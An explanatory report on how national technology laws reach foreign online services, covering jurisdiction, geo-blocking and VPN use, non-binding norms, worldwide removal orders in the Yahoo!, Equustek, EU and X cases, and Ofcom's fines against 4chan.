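# National technology laws, global digital services and proposals for shared norms

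## How law reaches a service based abroad, and what a non-binding norm is

Most of the websites, social platforms and AI models in daily use come from companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, but their users live almost everywhere. National parliaments make most laws (the European Union, which legislates for 27 states, is the main exception), and officials can enforce them with confidence only inside their own borders. Lawmakers also wrote many of these laws for one trade, such as hospitals or broadcasters, before the services that now do similar work existed. Governments have tried to address this partly by extending their own laws to foreign providers, and partly by agreeing with each other, and sometimes with companies, on shared principles that no court can enforce.

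In a hypothetical case, a company based in country B owns a pornography website. It rents servers in country A, and many of its visitors live in country C, whose parliament has just passed a law requiring every such site to check visitors' ages. The company has no office in C and does not want to comply. B is the home state, where the provider has its seat, and C is the host state, which receives the service regardless of where the servers are.

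### Making a rule and making it stick

The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law, distinguishes three powers that the word "jurisdiction" covers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law apply to someone, as when C's parliament words the age-check law to cover foreign sites. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the ability to bring someone before the country's courts or tribunals, as when a judge in C summons the company. Jurisdiction to enforce is the ability to compel obedience or punish disobedience. C can make the rule, judge the company under it and impose a fine, and still have no way to collect the money.

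To make rules for someone, a state needs a link to that person or their conduct. The handbook lists five: the conduct takes place in the state's territory or has effects there; the state's nationals carry it out; its nationals are the victims; it threatens a vital interest of the state, as forging the currency does; or it is one of the few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may prosecute. For online services, territory, effects and nationality matter most, and in the invented case they point to three different countries.

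| Country | Link to the site | Usual ground for a claim | What its officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The servers | Territory | Seize the servers or switch them off |
| B | The owner, its staff and its bank accounts | Nationality and territory | Fine the company, freeze its accounts, prosecute its managers |
| C | The readers | Effects | Act against anything the company has in C; order local networks to block the site |

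None of these claims cancels the others, so the company may have to obey three sets of rules at once. C's claim is the most open to dispute. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential American summary of the law from 1987, accepted such claims over conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" at home. The fourth edition, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces in an open casebook, keeps the substantial effect requirement but drops the reference to intention. Neither edition specifies how many readers in C make an effect substantial, so lawmakers often write a test into the statute, such as a significant number of local users or a service aimed at the local market.

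The 1987 text also required a claim to be reasonable, which might have helped C decide when to give way to B. The US Supreme Court declined to apply that limit in 1993, and in 2004 it called case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable". These are only American rulings, but no international body does the balancing for the courts.

An extraterritorial law is meant to bind people or companies outside the country that made it. Such laws existed before the web, and non-Western countries make them too. The Internet Society's *The Internet and Extra-Territorial Effects of Laws* (2018) gives as examples American sanctions statutes, the EU's data protection regulation and a 2011 change to China's criminal law that covers foreigners abroad who corrupt Chinese officials.

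Courts also apply their own tests before they hear a case. American judges, for instance, ask whether an absent defendant has "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. A company that ignores the summons will often lose by default, but the judgment has little effect on it until someone tries to collect.

Borders matter most in enforcement, which the American Society of International Law calls "primarily territorial". The United States may enforce a foreign judgment against property on American soil even if its own courts could not have heard the case, but it may not seize property abroad to satisfy even a valid American judgment. Police may not investigate or make arrests in another country without its consent. In 1911, the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish someone for harm they caused from outside it "if the state should succeed in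 getting him within its power".

C therefore needs assets or people within its reach. The simplest target is property in C, such as a bank account, an office, or money that advertisers there owe the company. C can also fine or arrest local staff, which is why some governments require foreign providers to appoint a local representative. If the company has neither assets nor staff in C, C can ask a court in B for help. Courts will often enforce a foreign judgment for a private debt, but they have traditionally refused to collect another state's penalties, taxes or regulatory fines, which is one reason British fines on an American message board can go unpaid. B may also protect the conduct that C punishes, as in the dispute over Nazi memorabilia between Yahoo! and France in the early 2000s.

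C's remaining option is to order internet providers in its own territory to block the site, which it can do without any help from A, B or the company. Blocking the site also cuts off adults who would have been willing to prove their age.

A large platform that sells advertising in country C has a lot to lose there and will usually comply with its law, or at least negotiate, but a small site with no money, staff or ambitions in C can ignore it. Enforcement therefore has the most effect on the companies that were already easiest to talk to, so high compliance among well-known companies is weak evidence that a law reaches the rest.

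### Geo-blocking and the way round it

The company in B can also refuse visitors from C, or show them a different version of the site, while it carries on as before elsewhere. To do this, which is called geo-blocking, the site looks up each visitor's internet address in a commercial database that matches addresses to countries, and serves or refuses the page accordingly. Geo-blocking lets one service obey several incompatible laws, but it leads to what the Internet Society calls fragmentation, where the same application behaves differently from one country to the next or is unavailable in some.

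A virtual private network (VPN) gets around a website's location-based restriction. The user in country C runs an app that sends all traffic through an encrypted connection to a server in country D, which passes the requests on. The website receives them from an address in D, so it serves the unrestricted page. The user's internet provider in C sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN, so an ordinary block on the site's address also fails.

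Britain offers the best recent evidence of how many people use VPNs, which can make a user appear to be abroad, to get around national rules. On 25 July 2025 it began to require age checks from services that carry pornography and other material harmful to children, and a user who appears to be abroad may never meet the check. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, estimates that 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps on their phones, up from 1.2 million before that date. The increase looks solid, but whether it will last is less certain. An earlier Ofcom series, based on another supplier's data, peaked at about 1.5 million and had fallen to 900,000 by November. The app data also don't show whether users are children or adults, or whether they are avoiding restrictions or protecting themselves on public Wi-Fi.

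Surveys give better evidence of motive. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Ten per cent said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location, and 24% said they had pretended to be someone old enough, often by giving a false date of birth. Privacy was the most common reason children gave for using a VPN. Ofcom's figure is lower, with 5% of children having used a VPN in the previous six months to reach age-restricted material or features. The questions differed between the two studies, and children may under-report to an interviewer. Both studies concern age checks, so they give only a rough idea of how well a geo-block on a whole service would work. Age checks and geo-blocks both seem to stop most casual visitors but few determined ones.

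Governments could in principle target VPNs. Jones (2026) argues in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* that closing every workaround would require identity checks, network surveillance and control over devices on a scale that most liberal democracies will not accept. Utah has started to enforce its age checks while its VPN provisions remain on hold, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*.

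### Laws for a trade and laws for an activity

A company can fall outside a country's law even when it is based there. Suppose the company in B moves its head office to C and starts a service that answers medical questions. If C protects medical records through a statute that binds hospitals and health insurers, the statute may not apply to the company, because it is neither. Such a statute is sector-specific, meaning that it covers one industry, kind of service or kind of organisation. A horizontal law covers an activity, such as processing personal data, in any industry, and would apply to the medical service from its first day.

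The Internet Society leans towards the horizontal approach when it advises lawmakers to "focus on the activity/behaviour, not the medium". On this view, email fraud is a form of fraud and may not need its own internet statute. A sector-specific law, however, can state exact duties and is enforced by a regulator that knows the industry. Horizontal laws have to use general words ("fair", "necessary", "appropriate"), and companies may wait years for courts to decide what those words require of a new product. Still, a general duty is more useful for a service that nobody foresaw when sector-specific laws don't cover it.

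### Treaties and promises

If C cannot reach the company on its own, it can seek an agreement with A and B. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. Non-binding norms, or soft law, are shared principles, declarations and pledges that no court can enforce as it would a treaty or statute.

Whether a document is binding depends on the shared intention of the participants, not on its title. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on this question. Fife (2026), as chair of the drafting committee, presented its first five provisional draft conclusions in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. A clause that declares the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show the participants' intention, though other provisions may contradict it, for instance by setting up a procedure for settling disputes. Without such a clause, lawyers have to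 weigh all the signs together, case by case. A non-binding agreement can also have indirect legal effects, since it may help courts interpret an existing treaty or become binding under a participant's domestic law. The Commission's project excludes private bodies, so a pledge by AI companies falls outside its definition, although it is soft law in the wider sense.

In a 1999 talk summarised in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Commitment and Compliance* (1999), the law professor Dinah Shelton mentioned two reasons why a state might sign something that nobody can enforce. It may wish to strengthen commitment to existing agreements and to lay a legal foundation for later ones. *Soft Law* (Shelton, 2008) adds that the lack of binding form rules out litigation, at least in the short term, while sincere expectations of compliance can remain. There seem to be five plausible ways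 for those expectations to affect what states do.

The most direct way for a non-binding norm to take effect is through copying, where A and B may each turn the shared principle into a statute. This matters for foreign services because once B has its own age-check law, B's officials can enforce it against the company at home, and C no longer has the problem of reaching a company based abroad.

Purchasers can also make a norm binding on suppliers, without a parliament. If ministries, banks or app stores in C write the norm into their contracts, a supplier that breaks it loses the sale or faces a claim for breach, and courts abroad are more willing to enforce a contract than a foreign fine. This works only on companies that want the business.

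Reputation is a weaker constraint. Journalists, investors and other governments can compare what a signatory promised with what it did, but only if the promise was specific enough to check. *Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) lists generality or specificity among four factors that the study's leaders expected to affect compliance, along with the institutional setting, regional diversity and the type of obligation. Reputational pressure also encourages paper compliance, in which a company publishes a policy that matches the norm but otherwise carries on as before.

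Non-binding norms also work through professional habit, though more slowly and less visibly. Engineers, auditors and lawyers learn a norm in training, put it into checklists and technical standards, and after some years follow it without knowing where it came from. This effect may last the longest, and it is the hardest to trace to any one declaration.

Finally, a norm can coordinate parties who already want the same thing. Two companies that both want to exchange warnings about an attack need a common format and a contact list far more than they need a court. Neither gains by breaking the norm, so no enforcement is needed. The success of such norms is therefore little evidence that a norm will work when following it means giving up something a state or company values.

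### Telling whether anything changed

The same four questions apply to a statute and a declaration: whether texts such as laws, contracts and company policies changed, whether conduct changed, whether the harm decreased, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. Answering the last question requires a baseline (the level before the rule), a comparison group (similar companies or countries not covered by the rule) and attention to timing, because a change that began two years before a declaration can hardly be its result.

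Britain's age-check rules are a useful test of whether a law changes what services do. The legal duties are plain and took effect on known dates. Across 32 services that Ofcom examined, users completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times the number in the previous six months. The ten largest pornography sites all now have checks. Estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult services fell by about a third, and the law is by far the most likely cause. Ofcom chose adult services for this analysis because, unlike social media companies, they mostly had no earlier checks that would distort the baseline.

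The size of the drop is less certain. The traffic data do not count people who turned on a VPN before they started browsing, so part of the one-third fall may be visits that still happen but are no longer recorded. Comparing sites that check ages with sites that do not would also be misleading, because some unchecked sites gained visitors, probably from sites that do. The figures are also limited as evidence about harm because they do not separate children from adults. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks.

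Non-binding norms are even harder to judge. They seldom set a deadline, and signatories choose whether to join. A company that already publishes safety reports can pledge to publish them without changing anything it does, so counting reports after the signing would credit the pledge with an existing practice. A better test compares the company's conduct after signing with its earlier conduct and with that of rivals that did not sign.

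## Court orders with worldwide reach: Yahoo!, Google and X

In the mid-1990s few governments had tried to apply their laws to foreign websites, and American legal scholars disagreed about whether any government could do so fairly or successfully. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that the internet had broken the connection between law and place. They said territorial law works because a government controls what happens on its land, people nearby feel most of the effects and have the best claim to make the rules, and travellers who cross a border know that the rules have changed. They thought none of this held online. Brazilians can open a Belgian website as easily as a Brazilian one, so on this view the Brazilian site affects them no more than the Belgian one, and a user who follows a link between the two sees no border.

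Johnson and Post expected enforcement to fail because governments could not inspect so much traffic, and determined users could make their connections appear to come from elsewhere, as VPN users now do. They also expected claims of authority to multiply. Minnesota's attorney general had asserted a right to regulate a foreign gambling site because a Minnesotan could open it. By the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate any American company with a web page, and every page would have to satisfy every country's law. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where operators and users would make most of the rules. Governments would defer to those rules, as they often do to the rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges, unless the rules damaged the vital interests of people outside.

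Goldsmith, in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), replied that the problem was old. People had long used the post and the telephone to do harm across borders, and courts had abandoned the idea that only one law can govern each transaction. In 1993 the US Supreme Court declined to weigh foreign interests and applied American competition law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because that conduct had effects in the United States. Such rulings place burdens on people elsewhere, which Goldsmith calls spillovers, but websites have spillovers too. For instance, members who agree on a forum's rules can still defame an outsider who never agreed to them.

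Goldsmith thought the fear that everyone would face every country's law was mostly theoretical because enforcement is limited. Tobago can pass a statute for the whole world, but few people have assets there for its officials to seize. He was not much troubled by evasion either. A state can act against local users and internet providers, and a rule that makes something harder to get can work without stopping everyone, just as bars check ages even though some teenagers carry fake IDs.

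Both sides drew on the case of CompuServe, an American online service with staff in Germany. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not yet block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. The sceptics saw this as one German state deciding what Americans could read. Goldsmith thought Germany was within its rights, since CompuServe could leave the country, its customers elsewhere had dozens of other services, and better filters would soon let it block more narrowly. *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (Post, 2002) later objected that principles designed for occasional cross-border disputes may not suit a network on which almost everything crosses a border.

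Goldsmith defended only the authority to regulate and took no position on whether particular rules were wise or compatible with free speech. The later court cases tested both accounts, because judges had to decide whether a company could tell where its users were and whether an order that applied only within the country was enough.

### Yahoo! in Paris and California

In April 2000 the French anti-racism group LICRA sued Yahoo! over Nazi memorabilia that users were auctioning on yahoo.com, and a Jewish student union soon joined the case. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. The site was in English, ran on servers in California and was aimed mainly at Americans, but anyone in France could open it. On 22 May the court ordered Yahoo! to block access from France to the auctions and to pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes.

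Yahoo! objected that the County Court of Paris had no authority over it and that no technology could do what the order required. The court rejected both objections in its *Interim Court Order* (2000) of 20 November, partly because Yahoo! was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France. Yahoo! therefore knew that it was addressing these visitors and had some means of recognising them.

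The court had asked three experts how well Yahoo! could do this. Their main estimate was roughly 70%. They reached it by multiplying two figures from the French association of internet providers, which said that its members handled 87% of home users and that about 79% of connections used addresses identifiable as French. Many of the remaining users had foreign-looking addresses through no choice of their own. French customers of AOL, for instance, appeared to be in Virginia.

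Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the success rate from 70% to almost 90%. That increase depended on users telling the truth, and nobody had tested whether they would. The third expert, Vinton Cerf, who had helped to design the internet's basic protocols, doubted that they would. He also asked why users all over the world should answer a question that only a French court wanted answered. At the hearing, however, he accepted the 70% figure. The judge added that Yahoo! could also refuse sales with a delivery address in France, a check that did not depend on internet addresses.

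The court gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day it failed to do so. In early 2001, as the deadline approached, Yahoo! banned items that promote or glorify groups known for racial hatred from its auctions and classified advertisements. The ban applied to all yahoo.com users, although the order concerned only users in France.

Yahoo! has always maintained that the ban had nothing to do with the order. The timing makes that hard to accept in full, but no available comparison would settle it. Yahoo! already refused to auction drugs, cigarettes and live animals, so adding one more category was a small change, and bad publicity might have led to the same policy without a court order. The ban was also incomplete. An American court later found copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale.

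Yahoo! did not appeal in France. In December 2000 it sued the two French groups in California, asking the court to declare that the orders had no force in the United States. A federal judge agreed in November 2001, ruling that enforcement would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A panel of the appeals court reversed the decision in August 2004 because it found no jurisdiction over the French groups, according to a case archive kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.

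Eleven Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the appeal in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme Et L'antisemitisme* (2006). Eight thought American courts could hear a case against the French groups, but three of those eight considered the dispute too hypothetical to decide. Those three and the three judges who found no jurisdiction formed a majority for dismissal. Yahoo! therefore lost its favourable ruling, and the appeals court never settled the free speech question.

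The three judges who found the dispute premature noted that the French court had imposed no penalty and that LICRA and the student union did not intend to ask for one while Yahoo! kept to its new policy. Even if the groups did ask, American courts usually refuse to collect foreign fines, and that refusal would almost certainly protect Yahoo! in the United States, whatever the First Amendment requires. The groups kept the right to enforce the orders in France if Yahoo! went back to its "old ways".

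The Yahoo! case supports Goldsmith on the facts about technology. Even in 2000, a website could recognise most French visitors, and that was legally sufficient. The case gives less support to the prediction that better filters would limit the effects of national rules to the countries that made them. Yahoo! had a tool that would have let it exempt its American users, but it still chose one policy for everyone.

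### Canada's order against Google

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia that made networking equipment, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and then using its trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location. Equustek therefore turned to Google, which had done nothing wrong, but whose search results led customers to Datalink's websites.

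Google first removed 345 individual pages from its search results, but only on google.ca, its Canadian site. Datalink then moved the material to new pages. In June 2014 a provincial judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and Google complied while it appealed.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Google did business in British Columbia, so the courts there had authority over it. A court with authority over a company may control its conduct abroad if the order would not work otherwise. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, and Canadians could also find its websites through foreign versions of Google, so an order limited to Google's Canadian site would not have prevented most of the harm to Equustek.

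Google's strongest objection concerned comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws. The majority called the conflict with foreign law "theoretical", because most countries would probably recognise Equustek's rights and Google had not identified a law that the order would make it break. If Google found one, it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order. The majority also saw no serious free speech issue in hiding websites that existed to sell goods in breach of court orders.

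The two dissenting judges accepted that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it. The order was supposed to last only until trial, but it gave Equustek so much that a trial had become pointless. In about five years, Equustek had not asked for judgment against the absent Datalink.

Google went to court in California the following month. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction against enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Judge Edward Davila relied on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what others publish. He did not decide whether the order also violated the First Amendment or comity. Equustek filed no defence, and according to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*,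 it had never planned to enforce the order in the United States. The ruling became final in December, but it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

Google then asked for a change to the order, as the Canadian majority had invited it to do. The Supreme Court of British Columbia refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). *Google attempted end run around Canadian courts fails* (Sookman, 2018) explains that Google had not shown that the order violated its First Amendment rights or core American values. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey both courts by leaving them out. On this approach, the people who lose access to a page have no part in the case, and the company can almost never prove a conflict over a removal order, because hardly any country requires a search engine to show a particular page.

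Goldsmith's argument that CompuServe's customers abroad could go elsewhere is also less convincing here. Everyone agreed that Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's results, which is why Equustek needed an order against Google. When people have few alternatives to a company, a worldwide order against it is most useful but also has the largest spillover.

### Two European rulings in 2019

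The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on worldwide removal twice within ten days, and many readers thought the two judgments conflicted.

EU data protection law sometimes entitles people to have links to accurate or once-accurate pages removed from searches for their own names. *Google v. CNIL*, decided on 24 September 2019, concerned how widely Google had to remove them. When Google granted such requests, it removed the links from its European sites. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted them removed from every version of the search engine and fined Google €100,000 in 2016 for refusing. CNIL did not accept Google's offer to hide the links from anyone searching from the country where the requester lived, whichever version they used.

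The Court agreed with CNIL that worldwide removal would protect people most fully. But many countries do not recognise this right, or balance it differently against the public's freedom of information. EU lawmakers had not decided how to strike that balance for people outside the EU. EU law therefore required Google to remove the links across the EU and to prevent or seriously discourage users there from finding them on its other sites. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020.

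Google's win was limited because the Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal. A national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information in each case.

*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, decided on 3 October, began when a Facebook user insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leader of the Austrian Greens, in a comment on a news article about refugees. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. Facebook blocked it in Austria after an injunction, but Glawischnig-Piesczek wanted identical and equivalent posts removed worldwide.

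The main obstacle was an EU directive that forbids states to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. The Court held that searching for one specified statement is not general monitoring. It held the same for reworded versions if the message stays essentially the same and the host does not have to make its own legal assessment. The directive set no geographic limit, so national courts could order worldwide removal within the bounds of international law, which the Court did not explain. Austria's Supreme Court approved a worldwide ban in 2020.

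The two judgments are compatible. Under both, EU law permits worldwide orders but does not require them, and national judges decide whether to issue one. The judgments differ in emphasis, which matters to companies. A judge applying *Google v. CNIL* has to weigh the interests at stake before extending an order beyond Europe, while *Glawischnig-Piesczek* gives almost no guidance on when a post that is illegal in Austria should be removed in Brazil.

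### Australia and the stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service at a Sydney church, and clips spread quickly. The next day Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them only from users in Australia. The regulator argued that this was not removal, because Australians could still watch the video with a VPN, and won a temporary order requiring X to hide the posts from everyone.

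In *eSafety Commissioner v. X Corp*, Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused on 13 May to extend that order. The statute required "all reasonable steps" to make the material inaccessible to users in Australia. Kennett accepted that geo-blocking left a gap that only worldwide removal would close, but did not consider it reasonable to let an Australian official decide what people in every other country may see. Parliament would have had to say much more clearly that it wanted such a result. Undisputed expert evidence also indicated that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce the order. The regulator dropped the case in June.

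The Canadian and Australian judges both faced the problem that a local order did not fully work, but they drew different conclusions from it. The Canadian judges treated that failure as justification for a global order, while Kennett saw the consequences of a global order as a reason to accept the failure. They differed partly because the Canadian judges were using a broad power to do what is fair and Kennett was interpreting a statute. The harm was also different, since every sale by Datalink took a possible customer from Equustek, wherever the buyer lived, while the Australian regulator's task was to protect viewers in Australia.

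The video may still have been harmful abroad. The man who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 had searched X for footage of the attack shown in the video shortly before he left home. Nobody can tell whether removing the video would have changed anything. Protecting people in England was a matter for British law.

### Leaks, spillovers and the latest rulings

Each ruling left a different group of people on the wrong side of the line.

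| Case | Reach that the court ordered or allowed | Who could still get through | Who lost access under another country's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! | France | 10–30% of French users, by the experts' estimates | Nobody under the order, though Yahoo!'s own ban was global |
| Equustek | Worldwide | People who used another search engine or knew the address | Google users outside Canada |
| *Google v. CNIL* | The EU, with more possible case by case | Searchers elsewhere, and Europeans who disguised their location | Nobody, unless a national authority goes further |
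| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Worldwide, if a national court so orders | People who found the insult on other sites | Facebook users outside Austria |
| *eSafety v. X* | Australia | Australians with a VPN | Nobody |

Users can evade an order that applies in only one country, but a global order lets that country decide what people elsewhere can see. Critics expect global orders to multiply. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court throws out Yahoo case over French web restrictions* (2006) reports that news organisations warned in the Yahoo! appeal that companies would restrict speech to the "lowest common denominator". EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) similarly argues about Equustek that if Canada may edit the search results the whole world sees, so may governments with much weaker protection for speech.

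The usual alternative to a worldwide order is fragmentation, in which each country's restrictions apply only within its borders. *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court's Delisting Order* (2017), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, treats this as the best outcome still available. A national block spares users in other countries, but it still censors people living under a repressive government.

Courts in other countries followed Canada in issuing worldwide orders, though some limited their scope. In October 2019 the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove worldwide any allegedly defamatory material about the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev that had been uploaded from India. For material uploaded from abroad, they only had to block access in India. This distinction gives the order a territorial basis, but uploaders in India can avoid worldwide removal by using a VPN to hide their location.

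The case for a global order seems strongest when the harm continues wherever people see the material and most countries would also treat it as unlawful. Stolen trade secrets come close to meeting both conditions, and intimate images published without consent meet them more fully. Political insults and Nazi memorabilia don't meet the second, because democracies disagree about whether they should be unlawful.

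A Canadian case from 2025 tests this reasoning. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and complaints about intimate images, had ordered X to remove an intimate image, but X hid it only from users in Canada. In September the tribunal imposed a penalty of C$100,000, reasoning that the person in the picture is also harmed when people abroad see it. X challenged the decision in court. The ruling extends the Canadian approach but does not settle the law, because the tribunal ranks well below the courts that decided the earlier cases.

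American courts may be able to decide a challenge to a foreign order on narrow grounds, as happened in a dispute between Brazil and the video platform Rumble. The Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Rumble, which is based in Florida, to close a fugitive commentator's account, not just hide it in Brazil. Rumble and Donald Trump's media company asked a federal court in Florida to block the order. In February 2025 Judge Mary Scriven declined because nobody had served the order through the proper treaty channels or tried to enforce it in the United States. Rumble therefore had no duty to obey it there, and there was no enforcement for the court to stop. Moraes had already ordered Brazilian internet providers to block the whole platform.

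## Collecting fines abroad: Ofcom and 4chan

Like Rumble, the American message board 4chan went to court in the United States to resist a foreign authority, Britain's Ofcom. Ofcom has demanded information from 4chan, fined it, asked again for the money and defended a lawsuit in Washington, but 4chan still refuses to pay.

Ofcom gets its powers from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users can see each other's posts, as well as search engines and pornography sites. Among other duties, providers must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and keep children away from pornography. The Act applies to more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside Britain, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million and 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue.

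### Why the Act covers 4chan

4chan is an imageboard, a forum where people post pictures and comment on them, usually anonymously. The American company that runs it says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. Ofcom therefore has no British bank account to seize or local staff to pursue.

The Act covers a foreign service if, among other grounds, it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is one of its target markets. Ofcom's evidence came from 4chan itself, which claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and said that over 7% of its users were in the UK, the largest share after the United States. 4chan also used the 7% figure to sell advertising, according to Ofcom's account in the American court opinion quoted by Reason.

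*Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, an article by the international law firm Katten, puts 4chan's British audience at about 1.4 million, or roughly 2% of the country's population if each visitor is a different person. The Act does not define "significant", so 4chan could dispute whether this is enough. But 4chan's link to Britain is much stronger than the one behind Minnesota's claim over a foreign gambling site. 4chan knew about its British audience and offered advertisers access to it.

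Ofcom's demands also have less effect on people elsewhere than the worldwide removal orders did. The Act protects people in the UK and does not require a platform to restrict what users in other countries see, as RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains. 4chan could check the ages of British visitors without changing anything for other users, but it disputes Britain's power to require anything of an American company.

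### From an information notice to £520,000

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice, a formal demand that it is a crime to ignore. Ofcom asked for the written record of 4chan's risk assessment for illegal content and for the company's worldwide revenue, which helps determine the maximum fine. According to 4chan, the notice warned of arrest and up to two years in prison.

4chan did not provide the information. In June Ofcom began investigating whether the site was meeting its other duties, and on 12 August it gave provisional notice of a fine. 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not delivered the documents properly. On 13 October Ofcom fined the site £20,000 for failing to respond (Figueiredo, 2025, *4chan fined under UK Online Safety Act for failing to respond*).

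Ofcom added £100 for each further day that 4chan did not respond, up to a limit of 60 days, which it considered proportionate to the breach. 4chan still did not respond, and Ofcom confirmed in a published reply in March 2026, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that the daily penalties had reached their maximum of £6,000. The extra £6,000 gave 4chan no reason to cooperate because the company had already decided not to pay.

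The second round of fines, also in March 2026, was much larger. Ofcom imposed £450,000 for the lack of age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over information missing from the terms of service. *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that 4chan refused to comply and answered with a cartoon of Ofcom as a giant hamster. Ofcom later repeated its demand for the £520,000. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, sent another hamster. The two rounds total £546,000, excluding any daily penalties under the March decision.

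### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, before the first fine became final, 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington, together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum. They asked the court to declare that Britain could not enforce the Act against them and to issue two permanent injunctions, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). They argued that enforcing the Act against American companies was unconstitutional.

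Yahoo! had brought a similar suit against two private French groups, but 4chan was suing a foreign country's regulator. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits unless an exception applies. In December, Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case on that ground, according to MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025).

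The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected this argument and dismissed the suit. He found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator and had not done the kind of thing private businesses ordinarily do (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

The forums objected that this result let Ofcom threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining out of reach of American courts. Contreras replied that Congress had chosen to give foreign governments this protection and could take it away. He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated any American's rights. He said the forums had used American courts as a "sword" when they should have used them as a "shield". They could challenge Ofcom in Britain, or raise their constitutional arguments in American courts if it tried to collect the fines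 there.

The companies appear well protected against foreign enforcement. The judge wrote that because they have no assets abroad, enforcing a judgment against them would probably require an American court. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and he cited a 1995 case in which one refused to enforce a British judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. He added that American courts do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties even when these are compatible with the Constitution.

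Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, argues that these remarks end the matter in practice. The remarks do not bind later courts, because the judge did not need them to dismiss the suit, and by Byrne's account neither side had argued the point about penalties. But they follow long-standing practice on foreign fines, so Byrne is probably right about collecting the fines.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne relies on this remark to claim that Ofcom has conceded defeat. That claim goes too far, because the remark was conditional and concerned collecting fines, and Ofcom can still ask a British court to have a site blocked.

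### How much Ofcom has collected

4chan is not unusual in refusing to pay. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom imposed fines totalling £6.1 million, excluding daily penalties, on nine companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based. These figures come from an August reply that Ofcom also published as *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom would not say how much of the money it had received, because the law restricts what it may disclose about particular businesses.

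Seven weeks later, Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee by letter that Ofcom had issued a total of 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two of the providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

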